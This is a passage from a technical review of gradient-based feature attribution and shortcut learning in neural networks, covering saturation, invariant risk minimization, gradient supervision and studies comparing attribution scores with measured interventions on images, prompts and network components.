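Prediction error cannot fully explain other results in that line of work. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* reports that networks relied more on the simpler feature even when it predicted the label less well. But *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that networks' top-ranked components do respond to the photograph. During training, a network may therefore learn something about a harder feature that its predictions do not show.

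Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the preference as a trade-off between the length of a rule and the number of bits needed to correct its errors. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and another 0.5 bits per example to correct, while a causal feature takes 1,000 bits to describe and 0.2 bits per example to correct. The causal feature gives the shorter total only with more than 3,000 examples. More data can thus lead a network to drop a crude shortcut. But if the complicated feature is the unreliable one, more data can lead the network to adopt it, and Marty and colleagues identify cases where limiting the data prevents this. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks switched features in the order this theory predicts.

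The optimiser also affects how quickly a network learns each feature. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with an idealised version of Muon, a newer optimiser, in a two-layer linear network. Gradient descent learns the main patterns in the data one at a time, starting with the strongest, while the idealised Muon learns them all at the same speed. This removes one source of starvation, but the network may also pick up spurious features, so causes won't necessarily get more weight. Sounds can also suppress each other during training. In *Whence the Voice?* (2026), a network learns to locate two sources of sound in a video, and the source with the stronger initial match suppresses the training gradients for the other.

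Shortcuts remain common in systems far larger than these examples:

- *Confusion-Aware In-Context-Learning for Vision-Language Models in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) lists the cues that earlier studies found in language models, such as frequent labels, the order of the prompt and particular words.
- *GridVQA-X* (2026) describes models that answer questions about a picture from the wording of the question, without using the picture.
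- *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes some invented objects in such models' answers to objects and backgrounds that often appear together in the training data.

Most of this evidence concerns the models' outputs and doesn't establish that the neglected features have weak gradients. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) still found that shortcuts strongly influenced ordinary image classifiers on Waterbirds, a data set that links each type of bird with a background and then tests classifiers on birds with mismatched backgrounds. Guidance from a language model improved the results. The paper also presents heat maps showing the guided classifier focusing on the bird, but the accuracy on mismatched backgrounds is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the maps being right.

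For robots that follow spoken or written instructions, *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) proposes a test that needs no gradients. Suppose that in training, the instruction to pick up a cup always came with a blue tablecloth and the instruction to open a drawer with a red one. The test swaps the tablecloths and counts how often the robot attempts the task that went with the cloth in training instead of the task it was instructed to do.

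### A feature the model uses but has stopped responding to

Sundararajan and colleagues were surprised to find saturation in an accurate image classifier, because saturated units are known to hold back training. In their 2016 paper, they hypothesize that the gradients of important features are sizable early in training and shrink only after the network has learned those features well, when the input lies far from the boundary between classes. This is plausible given how the loss works, but testing it would require tracking the same features' input gradients through training.

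Some of the flattening comes from the loss itself and doesn't affect the ranking of features. For two classes, the loss gradient is

∂L/∂xⱼ = −σ(−m) · ∂m/∂xⱼ, where σ(−m) = 1/(1 + e^m).

The factor that slows training, σ(−m), scales every feature's loss derivative equally. In the toy X-ray classifier, the loss derivatives for cloudiness and the hospital's mark were −0.24 and −0.36 at a margin of 2. At a margin of 5 they would be about −0.013 and −0.020. The mark's derivative is 1.5 times the cloudiness derivative in both cases, so a heat map scaled to its own brightest pixel would look the same.

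The shared factor does matter when someone compares raw loss gradients between films, because a film that the model classifies confidently will seem to contain no important features. With more than two classes, the ranking of features can also change. The loss gradient is then a sum of terms, one for each wrong class, weighted by that class's probability. All the terms shrink as the network grows confident, but some shrink faster than others, so the features that separate the correct class from the most probable wrong class come to dominate the gradient.

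Saturation in a single feature is more serious. Take the model

f = tanh(3c) + 0.2s,

where c is a causal feature and s a spurious one, both equal to 1. The function tanh rises steeply around zero and levels off near −1 and 1. The derivative for c is 3(1 − tanh²3), or about 0.03, while the derivative for s is 0.2. A saliency map would therefore rank the spurious feature almost seven times higher. Larger changes give a different answer:

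| Feature lowered from 1 by | Fall in f if the feature is c | Fall in f if the feature is s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.20 |
| 2 (a flip to −1) | 1.99 | 0.40 |

Flipping c changes the output about five times as much as flipping s. If the features can only be −1 or 1, the flip in the last row is the only possible change, and the gradient ranks the features in the wrong order. Gradient times input gives the same wrong ranking here because both features equal 1. Integrated gradients give the right answer with a baseline of −1 for each feature, because this model adds the two effects.

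A model that really does neglect c can have almost exactly the same gradients at this input. One example is 0.03c + 0.2s, whose output changes by only 0.06 when c is flipped. When a known cause has a weak gradient, changing the feature substantially and rerunning the model shows which kind of model it is.

Saturation can also hide a shortcut. In the model 0.2c + tanh(3s), the shortcut s has a small gradient when it saturates, so the model appears to rely mainly on the causal feature c. For an auditor, this error is more dangerous than overlooking the causal feature. If saturation follows successful learning, as Sundararajan and colleagues suggest, it should often hide shortcuts, because networks learn those first.

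Looking at many inputs helps only if the output is still changing at some of them. If c is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average squared derivative of the original model is about 2 for c and 0.04 for s, so the causal feature ranks far higher. If c is always −1 or 1, the averages are about 0.0009 for c and 0.04 for s, and c still looks unimportant.

### Conditions under which gradients recover causes

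The January 2026 paper *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* is the main evidence against the idea that training hides causes. It uses averages of this kind to work out which variables affect which others over time. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learns to predict the next value of several variables, such as readings from different sensors, from their recent values. The paper proves that the gradients of a perfect predictor reveal the true causal graph under four main assumptions:

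- Hidden influences do not create a dependence between the target and features that don't cause it, once the direct causes are known.
- No variable affects another within the same time step.
- The model sees far enough back to include every direct cause.
- Effects do not cancel one another exactly.

The quantity in the theorem is

Hⱼ = E[(∂ log p(Y | X)/∂xⱼ)²],

where X contains all the past values, Y is the next value of one variable, and p(Y | X) is the true probability of Y given the past. The theorem states that Hⱼ is greater than zero exactly when xⱼ is a direct cause of Y. If the noise is Gaussian with a constant variance, Hⱼ is the average squared gradient of the best prediction, divided by that variance.

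Under the proof's assumptions, other past values carry no further information about Y once the direct causes are known, so the best prediction does not depend on them and their gradients are zero everywhere. But a direct cause always adds information that the other inputs lack, so the predicted distribution must change with it for at least some input values.

This is consistent with the regression example, where the model's inputs included X₂, an effect of the target. A forecaster's inputs all come from the past, so none of them can be an effect of the value it predicts. But an X-ray classifier's inputs can include effects of the disease, since the disease comes before the picture, and the hospital's mark shares a hidden cause with the diagnosis.

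The theorem is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. It separates zero from nonzero averages, but does not establish whether a larger gradient means a stronger cause. A saturated cause still has an average above zero, but the researchers keep only the k highest-scoring inputs for each variable, and a heavily saturated cause could fall below that cut-off. They also compute the scores with layer-wise relevance propagation rather than the plain gradient, averaging the absolute value of each input multiplied by a modified gradient.

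In simulations of up to 50 variables with an average of three direct causes each, the transformer found the true links about as well as established methods or better. It compared best with them when there were many variables, long delays or nonlinear effects, and its accuracy improved with more data. These simulations are evidence about causes because the researchers built the causal graph themselves. The scores also correlated strongly with how much the model's predictions changed when the researchers changed its inputs, but this shows only that the scores describe the model well, which they could do even if it had learned the wrong causes.

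Results on more realistic data were mixed. The CausalTime benchmark provides reference graphs for air quality, traffic and medical data, and the table shows the AUC for finding the links in those graphs.

| Method | Air quality | Traffic | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, read through gradients | 0.866 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| Two-layer network, read through gradients | 0.913 | 0.635 | 0.872 |
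| JRNGC-F, a specialised method | 0.928 | 0.729 | 0.754 |

The small transformer had one layer and was trained with a penalty that pushed gradients towards zero, so its gradients are not those of an ordinarily trained model. Chronos-2, a large forecasting model, gave good forecasts on simulated data it had not trained on, but recovered the causal links less well.

Hidden variables are the most important limitation. As their number grew, the transformer found more false links, and traditional methods handled them better. Passing the transformer's graph to another method designed for hidden variables improved the results substantially. According to the paper, a flexible model may also rely on spurious correlations when it has too little data for the complexity of the system.

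### Training for stable relationships

Arjovsky and colleagues propose invariant risk minimization, a method designed to make a model rely on causes by using data from several environments, such as different hospitals. The method searches for a representation of the input for which the same final layer is best in every environment. In their regression example, the best weights on X₁ and X₂ are 0.09 and 0.91 when s = 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 when s = 20. If the model uses only X₁, the best weight is 1 in both environments.

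The practical version, IRMv1, minimises

Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ (dRᵉ(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)²],

where Φ is the model's prediction, Rᵉ is its average loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative asks whether multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly different from 1 would reduce the loss in that environment. The model 0.1X₁ + 0.9X₂, which is best at s = 9, has a derivative of 0 there, but at s = 20 the derivative is −1.98. In the original example, where X₁ also has variance s, only two linear models have a derivative of zero in both environments. One is X₁ itself and the other always predicts zero, which the ordinary loss rules out.

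Arjovsky and colleagues also tested the method on coloured digits. The label depends on whether the digit is below 5, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. Each picture's colour then follows the label 80% or 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test. Colour is thus an effect of the label, like X₂. Pezeshki and colleagues repeated the test with spectral decoupling:

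| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test accuracy with the digit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.1% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% | 9.4% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.5% | 67.1% | 49.6% |

The last column shows that invariant risk minimization made the network ignore colour, since the network could only guess once the digit was removed. With spectral decoupling, the network still responded to colour but also learned to use the digit. The two methods have similar test accuracy, but a correct attribution should give colour almost no score in the first network and a clear score in the second.

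This experiment is weaker evidence of starvation than it appears. In the combined training data, colour matches the label 85% of the time and the digit only 75%, so the most accurate rule follows the colour whenever the two disagree. Favouring colour was therefore statistically justified in ordinary training, as in the regression example. Both remedies work by sacrificing accuracy on the training data. Pezeshki and colleagues also acknowledge that the settings for all the methods were chosen using the test environment, which a developer could not do for an environment that has not yet occurred.

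Later work on IRMv1 has mostly been discouraging. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that IRMv1 can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems similar to the original examples, and can then do worse in new environments than ordinary training. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) concludes that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance and can overfit by relying on spurious features. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a study of language data in which IRMv1 improved little on ordinary training, and adds that its performance depends on the amount of data and on how common and strong the spurious correlation is.

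Part of the problem is that the penalty measures invariance only indirectly. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) explains that full invariance requires the target's distribution, given the representation, to be the same in every environment, while the method requires only that the same predictor be best. If the mark had the same relationship to pneumonia in every training hospital, the penalty would not discourage the model from using it. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for linear models, which requires more environments as the representation grows, but could not prove a similar result for nonlinear networks. According to *DivIL* (2025), the penalty may also discard stable features, particularly when there are few environments.

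### Training the gradient itself

Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, act on the gradient directly. They use pairs of examples that differ as little as possible but have different labels, such as a film review and a copy that someone has edited from positive to negative. The difference between the two inputs shows which change ought to change the answer. Their method, gradient supervision, adds a term to the loss that is smallest when the model's gradient points in that direction:

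L = 1 − (g · d)/(‖g‖ ‖d‖),

where g is the gradient at one example and d is the vector from that example to its partner. Suppose two X-rays differ only in cloudiness, so that d points along the first feature. The toy classifier's gradient of (2, 3) gives a loss of 1 − 2/√13, or 0.45. The loss reaches zero only if the derivative for the mark is zero and the one for cloudiness stays positive.

They tested this on four tasks. The results for two of them show the benefit of the edited examples separately from the benefit of the gradient term.

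| Training | Film reviews: accuracy on edited reviews | Photographs: average precision on unusual combinations of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original examples only | 55.3% | 54.8 |
| With edited examples | 88.7% | 56.0 |
| With edited examples and gradient supervision | 91.2% | 57.7 |
| The same, with random pairs | 52.0% | 56.1 |

For film reviews, most of the improvement comes from adding the edited examples, and gradient supervision adds another 2.5 percentage points. For photographs, gradient supervision adds at least as much as the edited examples. Pairing examples at random removed the benefit in both cases, so the gain comes from the information in the pairs, not from constraining the gradient itself. Teney and colleagues note that their language experiments used simple models and little data. The film-review model trained on only 3,414 examples, including the edited ones.

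Better accuracy on edited examples suggests that the models depend more on the right features. But a network could also satisfy the gradient term in ways that do not help. For softmax tasks with several classes, the term supervises the gradient of a single logit. Srinivas and Fleuret showed that a network can change this gradient without changing any prediction.

A network could also get around the objective through saturation, by learning to respond to the hospital's mark with a steep step halfway between 0 and 1. Its gradient for the mark would be zero on every real film, with or without the mark, so the gradient term would not penalize it, even though adding the mark would still change the diagnosis.

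## How attributions compare with measured interventions

If a network's output jumped sharply in response to the hospital's mark, the gradient on any real film would not show the jump, but an analyst would find it by adding the mark and running the network again. Several studies have made such changes, measured the effects and compared them with gradient scores. Some alter the input, for example by pasting a tag on an X-ray or replacing a word in a prompt. Only these directly test whether gradients identify the input features that matter. Others switch off connections or blocks of neurons inside a network. Their evidence is indirect, but they can test every component in turn, which makes it easier to see why a gradient score and a measured effect disagree.

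*Is Saliency Really Captured By Gradient?* (Yasin, Hare and Marcu, 2024) questions whether gradients identify important features. A gradient by definition measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, but a feature can affect the output this way without being important.

### Finding a signal that nobody suspects

An auditor who already suspects that a model relies on a hospital's mark can add the mark to some X-rays and check whether the diagnoses change. Attributions would be more valuable if they revealed a signal that nobody had thought to test. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether attributions can do this by planting signals in the training data. They pasted a hospital's tag on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to sort X-rays by bone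 age. They also tried a striped pattern and a blurred background, and ran tests on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

To check that a network used a signal, the researchers added the signal to images that lacked it and that the network had not put in the class associated with it. They counted the network as relying on the signal if more than 85% of these images moved to that class, and as normal if fewer than 10% moved for each of the three signals.

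They then compared attribution maps by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The ideal map for a network that relies on the tag shows only the tag. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the plain gradient and the second for integrated gradients.

| Maps compared | Bone age | Knee | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged image, network that relies on the tag, against the ideal map | 0.65, 0.67 | 0.51, 0.47 | 0.71, 0.79 |
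| Tagged image, normal network, against the same ideal map | 0.56, 0.46 | 0.42, 0.41 | 0.76, 0.77 |
| Untagged image, one network against the other | 0.37, 0.35 | 0.32, 0.35 | 0.42, 0.39 |

When the tag is in the picture, the maps highlight it, even for networks that passed the test for ignoring it. On the dog photographs, the normal network's gradient map is closer to the ideal map than the gradient map of the network that relies on the tag. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted would therefore learn little about whether the network used it.

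Some of these false alarms may reflect a real response to the tag. The check recorded only whether the predicted class changed, and a network can respond without changing its prediction, as may have happened with the uninformative block in BlockMNIST. Recording the change in the logits would have shown how much the normal networks responded.

The last row concerns an auditor who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues reason that she will have no warning if the two networks produce similar maps. The similarities are fairly low, so the maps did differ, but this is little help in practice because she has no normal version of her network to compare it with, and a map of an untagged film cannot highlight a tag that isn't there. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background, even when the blur was in the image.

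They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. For classifiers that relied on such a signal, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only the predictions. Among those who saw SmoothGrad maps, which average the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, it was 3 with or without the warning.

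The median fell to 2, a rejection, only for people who had the warning and saw results from the method of Kim and colleagues, which takes the gradient along the direction of a concept the user names. This method gave fewer false alarms than the maps, but it also missed the blur. So the gradient was most useful to people who already knew which feature to test, and they could have tested it by editing the image.

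### Bright pixels and useful pixels

The false alarms raise the question of how much a map depends on the network at all. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so it was a clue to the class. In the second, half of each had the same watermark, so it carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks. They trained networks on each version and tested them on all three.

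| Trained on | AUC, watermark as a clue | AUC, watermark uninformative | AUC, no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark as a clue | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermark uninformative | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first row shows that the first group of networks used the watermark, since they did much worse once it stopped predicting the class. The second group's performance barely changed.

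The attributions barely reflected this difference. The researchers divided the average score in the watermarked area by the average score over the whole image. For all five methods tested, including integrated gradients, the ratio was about 2 when the test image had the watermark and about 1 when it didn't. The presence of the watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative during training accounted for 2% or 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use a network, produced a similar pattern.

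A further experiment suggests why. The researchers stored the same pictures with the colours inverted, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white, and trained new networks. Accuracy was about the same, but the watermark now lowered the integrated-gradients ratio for the first two groups of networks. This would be expected with a baseline of zero, the usual default, because integrated gradients tend to give larger scores to pixels with values far from the baseline. Inverting the colours changes a bright pixel's stored value from 0.9 to 0.1. In a linear model, this would make its score nine times smaller, even if the picture and the prediction were the same.

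A second study darkened some whole pictures of animals and lightened some of vehicles, so that lightness became a clue to the class. A network trained on these pictures relied heavily on lightness: its AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer correlated with the class. Four of the five attribution methods gave lightness more importance in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, regardless of what the network had learned.

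The case against the maps is strong but incomplete. The watermark received its highest scores in the third group of networks, which were trained on images without it. Clark and colleagues accept that a feature's absence from the training data can raise its score, though they consider salience the main influence. Those networks also performed slightly worse on watermarked images, so the watermark probably disrupted them, and the high scores may be partly correct. Clark and colleagues ran every network on each test picture with and without the watermark, so they could have measured the watermark's effect as the difference between the two outputs and compared it directly with the score. They also did not test the plain gradient, which is not multiplied by brightness.

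### Editing one property step by step

It would be better to predict the effect of a specific change to a specific image. Penzel and Denzler attempt this in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*. They trained one cat-and-dog classifier on ordinary photographs, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. They then had an image-editing model darken or lighten an animal's fur in steps, following a written instruction more strongly each time, and recorded the classifier's output at every step.

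Their score is the average size of the change in the output from one step to the next. They average over the steps because the output can change direction, which a single derivative at the starting value would miss. For example, a network that estimates age might give a higher age when a person's brown hair turns grey, then a lower one when it turns white, since some young people bleach their hair.

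For one light-furred dog, the score for fur colour was 0.0099 in the ordinary classifier and 0.0109 and 0.0110 in the two biased ones. The three networks were almost equally sensitive to fur colour, but only the biased two changed their prediction with it. In all three, the score for darkening the background was at most a tenth of the score for fur colour. Even a correctly measured sensitivity therefore doesn't show whether a change will alter the decision, which also depends on how far the output is from the threshold.

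They then compared how well each method predicted whether the fur edit would change the answer. For the attribution methods, they used the difference between the maps before and after the edit, and chose the cut-off that made each method most accurate.

| Classifier | Property score | Integrated gradients | Covering patches of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.1% | 84.8% | 84.7% |
| Trained on dark cats and light dogs | 84.3% | 64.8% | 67.7% |
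| Trained on light cats and dark dogs | 82.2% | 64.1% | 67.1% |

The comparison favors the property score, because the score is computed from the network's outputs on the edited images and the target is whether those same outputs cross the threshold. The score is therefore more a summary of the measurement than a prediction of it. The near-identical results in the first row suggest that a method could do well there by always predicting no change. The results for the biased networks are more informative, because a large change in the map was a poor sign of a changed decision. This problem isn't specific to gradients, since covering patches, which measures real changes in the output, did only slightly better.

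Four networks that classify skin lesions gave a similar result. The researchers blended a coloured patch into pictures of melanoma. In the training data, such patches appeared with healthy moles. The researchers' score predicted changes in the networks' diagnoses with 93% to 96% accuracy, compared with 74% to 79% for integrated gradients.

Edits by a generative model can go wrong, for example by altering more than the fur, and Penzel and Denzler show some failures. In one experiment they avoided the problem by photographing toy animals on a turntable, which changed the viewing angle but not the animal's identity. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, matched the animals most strongly with their correct names, such as "elephant", when they stood sideways, and much less strongly when they faced the camera or turned away.

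### Replacing words in a prompt

Language models are easier to test this way because a word is a meaningful unit, and replacing one usually leaves text that a person might have written. The models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Gradient-based attribution methods take the gradient with respect to those numbers.

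In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) gave four small language models lists of records such as "river: M", mixed with ordinary prose, and asked for the letter that went with a given word. In each prompt, they picked 12 tokens, some from the relevant record and some from elsewhere, and replaced each one with another of the same kind. They measured how much the logit of the correct letter shifted relative to that of a letter that was in none of the records.

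The average rank correlation between gradient times input and these effects was 0.18 to 0.33, depending on the model and the prompt layout. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Measurement noise does not explain such low correlations. The effects of two different replacements for the same token correlated at 0.59 to 0.71. From this, Jin and colleagues estimate that a perfect attribution score could correlate at about 0.86 to 0.91 with the average of the two effects.

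The paper's own score, which uses no gradients, follows the strongest single route of attention from a token to the answer. It reached 0.52 to 0.63 on the same prompts. Scoring tokens only by their closeness to the answer was nearly useless, but simply marking the tokens that belonged to the relevant records reached 0.65 to 0.70, higher than the paper's score. Much of the task was to separate those tokens from the rest, and gradient times input did poorly even at this.

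Jin and colleagues also used a gradient score that did not match the change they made. Gradient times input estimates the effect of setting a token's embedding to zero, but they replaced it with another token's embedding. Suppose the embedding has two numbers, (3, 1) for the original token and (3, −1) for its replacement, and the derivative with respect to each number is 1. Gradient times input gives 3 + 1 = 4. The replacement changes only the second number, by −2, so the predicted change in the output is −2. Three quarters of the gradient times input score comes from the first number, which both tokens share. Jin and colleagues did not test a score built from the difference between the embeddings, so their result counts against gradient times input more than against the gradient itself.

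In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) removed parts of the input instead of replacing them. They hid random halves of a text from three larger language models and measured how the probability of the model's response changed. If a set of scores is good, the sum of the scores for the visible parts should predict these changes. The size of the gradient predicted them consistently less well than a score learned from attention weights, for both single tokens and whole sentences.

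Here too the gradient was at a disadvantage. The learned score was trained on the effects of about 64,000 removals of the same type as those in the test. The gradient score is a sum of absolute values over a sentence's tokens, so it has no sign and tends to favour long sentences. For each text, Cohen-Wang and colleagues also fitted one score per part to as many as 256 measured removals, and these scores predicted the effects of further removals well. A list of scores can therefore describe, at least roughly, how a language model depends on its prompt, so the format does not explain the gradient's poor result. Such a list may not work for images, where every attribution method was close to chance in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments on eight data sets.

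How well attributions match interventions also depends on the gradient score. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) tests scores that account for the whole next-token distribution, or for the model's uncertainty, instead of a single logit. In token-removal tests, these scores beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and data set.

How well attributions match interventions also depends on the kind of text. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaced the top-ranked tokens with blanks. On a collection of hateful posts, removing the tokens that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered accuracy considerably, because the method picked out the explicit slurs, but it missed words that mattered because of their context. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) hid tokens from a Llama model as it recalled facts, answered questions about a passage or judged film reviews.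 Its new method outperformed integrated gradients on all three tasks.

These tests remove a token in different ways. They replace it with a blank or another word, or block the model's attention to it. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) instead removes the token's information from the probability of the response. A method that does well on one of these tests may do badly on another, and none of the comparisons above includes a gradient score fitted to the type of removal it was supposed to predict.

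### Matching the score to the intervention

The clearest evidence comes from *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026), which studied a simulated network whose wiring follows a map of the motion-detecting part of a fruit fly's brain. The network has 604 types of connection, few enough to switch off one at a time. Dhawan did this in ten trained copies of the network and measured the effect on each copy's estimate of the direction of motion.

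Switching off a connection can mean several things, including setting its value to zero or replacing that value with an average from other films. If the value is steady at 5 and the output changes by 2 for each unit, setting it to zero should change the output by about 10. If the average is also 5, replacing the value with the average changes nothing. The results differ because only the first method removes the steady part of the value, which accounts for most of that method's effect.

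Edge attribution patching, the simpler of the two scores tested, multiplies the gradient by the change the intervention makes. The other, integrated gradients, moves all the connections together from the replaced state to the normal one. The table shows each score's rank correlation with the measured effects of all 604 interventions, averaged over the ten networks and two tasks. The AUC measures how well each score separates the 20 connections with the largest effects from the rest.

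| Score built for | Intervention measured | Edge attribution patching: correlation, AUC | Integrated gradients: correlation, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.89, 0.93 | 0.70, 0.94 |
| Zero | Average | 0.13, 0.93 | 0.06, 0.92 |
| Average | Average | 0.87, 0.97 | 0.48, 0.95 |

Using the wrong baseline nearly eliminated the correlation, and matching the baseline restored it. The AUC changed much less, because a mismatched score can still find most of the important connections while being nearly worthless as a ranking of all 604. Such a score may be good enough for deciding where to look, but not for estimating the size of an effect. Even with a matched baseline, the top 20 connections from edge attribution patching included only about 13 of the 20 strongest.

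Integrated gradients did worse on the correlation than the simple gradient, even with the right baseline. This is probably because their path changes all the connections at once, while the experiment changed one and left the others alone. The simple gradient at the normal state is closer to that experiment. The impossibility theorem describes the same gap between dividing credit for a joint change and measuring the effect of a single change, and here the gap appears in trained networks that were not built as counterexamples.

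The measured effect can also be wrong. In some runs, Dhawan took the average current from the same film he was testing and found that this average contained information about the direction of motion. The connection therefore still transmitted some of the information he meant to remove.

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) found moderate agreement between integrated gradients and measured interventions in two language models, using a baseline that mostly matched the intervention. To study how a hint in the prompt affects a model's written reasoning, they trained a small module to edit the model's internal state at every token, so that the model would respond as if someone had added or removed the hint. They then removed one edit at a time and measured how much worse the model imitated that response. Integrated gradients,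 with no edits as the baseline, had a median rank correlation with these effects of 0.58 in a Gemma model and 0.68 in a DeepSeek model.

The size of each edit, which requires no gradients, gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.53. A fair measure of the gradients' contribution is therefore the gain over edit size alone, which is 0.22 for one model and 0.15 for the other. Each correlation also rests on only ten edits, five with the highest attributions in the text and five chosen at random. Mixing extremes with ordinary cases makes a ranking easier to get right, so a correlation over all the edits would probably be lower.

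The attributions unexpectedly highlighted the spaces, line breaks and punctuation in the response, together with the wording of the question. Im and colleagues then tested these attributions with an intervention, which is a good way to use such scores. They replaced the original model's internal states at those tokens with states from a run with the other prompt, and this reproduced a substantial part of the hint's effect.

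*Matryoshka attribution* computes integrated gradients along a path from the model's internal states for one prompt to those for another. Its tests replace components' states with those from the second prompt, so the attributions and the interventions use the same change in state. For some kinds of component, integrated gradients were about as good as the learned scores, or better, at finding a small set that preserved the answer. In rankings of whole blocks, the weaker gradient methods agreed with the learned ranking on the attention heads and differed from it mainly on the feed-forward blocks.

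### Parts that stand in for one another

A matched score can still disagree with the effect of removing one feature, because another feature may be enough to keep the output the same. Suppose a hospital prints its mark in two corners of every film, and a network outputs min(1, x₁ + x₂), where each x is 1 if that mark is present and 0 if not. With both marks present, the output is 1 and the gradient is zero for each mark. Erasing either mark leaves the output at 1, and erasing both lowers it to 0. Integrated gradients with a blank film as the baseline give each mark ½, because the output rises over the first half of the path and is flat over the second.

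An auditor who erased one mark at a time, or who read the gradient, would conclude that the network ignores the marks. The path-based scores from integrated gradients are the better guide here. The three results measure different things, but only these scores, which add up to 1, show that the marks matter together.

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) describes redundancy of this kind in small transformers that learned to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Ye scored each network's 20 components, rather than its inputs, by the size of the loss gradient with respect to each component's weights, averaged over many lists. Ye then compared these scores with the drop in accuracy when a component's output is replaced by its average. The rank correlation was 0.72 for reversing and 0.27 for sorting, and it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 among the ten sorting networks.

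Many components of the sorting networks had large gradients but seemed dispensable when removed individually. Removing one lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. The redundancy is considerable, but Ye's fourteenfold figure overstates it because it compares one component with a whole group. The ten networks had 35 such attention heads in total, an average of 3.5 each. If the joint test removed all of a network's heads of this kind, adding their individual losses would predict a drop of about 11 points, and the actual drop was about four times that.

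This also changes how to interpret the low correlation. Ye concludes that the gradient overrates these components, but removing the two most overrated from each sorting network lowered accuracy by 25.4 points on average, compared with 13.9 points for the two most underrated. The results varied widely between networks, but they suggest that the components Ye considers overrated deserved their high gradient ranking, and that removing components one at a time had understated their importance. On reversal, however, removing the underrated components lowered accuracy more, by 36.4 points compared with 10.1.

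Dhawan found the same limit when he ranked the fly network's connections by their individually measured effects, kept only the top of the list and switched off the rest. A typical network needed 320 of its 604 connections to behave roughly as before. Ranking by integrated gradients required the same number. The measured effects worked no better than the imperfect gradient scores because neither ranking accounts for how the connections work together.

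The metal token on chest X-rays may be a real case of redundancy, because the rest of the film also reveals the hospital.

### What a decisive test would need

Gradients have agreed most closely with interventions in the fly network, where the score used the same replacement as the experiment and only one connection changed at a time. The input experiments lack at least one of these conditions, so they can't yet show how well gradients would do on images or prompts if both were met.

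Such a test should begin with features whose effects are already known. For a pneumonia network, one could train one version on X-rays where the hospital's mark predicts the disease and another on X-rays where it doesn't, then measure how much adding the mark shifts each network's logits. The mark's attribution score should differ between the networks as much as the measured shift does. Editing X-rays can't reveal what makes a patient ill, so learning about the causes of the disease as well would require simulated data, as in the 2026 work on transformers and time series.

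Interventions should produce images that could occur in practice. Removing a hospital's mark from an X-ray, for example, leaves an image that could have come from another hospital. If a black square covers the mark instead, the network's output may change mostly because the square is unfamiliar. Changing properties such as fur colour or lung shape realistically requires using an editing model and checking the results by eye, or taking new pictures.

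Matching the baseline to the intervention can make the test impossible to fail. If the film and its baseline differ only in the mark, completeness guarantees that the integrated gradients of the logit sum to the measured effect. A test that the attributions could fail would use one baseline that differs from the film in many features, perhaps the mark, a chest drain and the cloudiness of the lungs. It would then replace each feature alone with its baseline version and compare the measured effect with that feature's score. The plain gradient, multiplied by the change in each feature, should be tested the same way.

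Every result also needs to be compared with a trivial score, such as brightness or an edge filter for images, the size of the edit for internal edits, or a marker of where the answer is for prompts. Repeating the intervention with a different replacement shows how much of the remaining error is noise.

The researchers would also have to decide in advance whether a score should predict the effect of removing a feature alone or together with others. In the example of the two marks, scores of ½ each add up to the effect of removing both marks, but neither score matches the effect of removing its mark alone.
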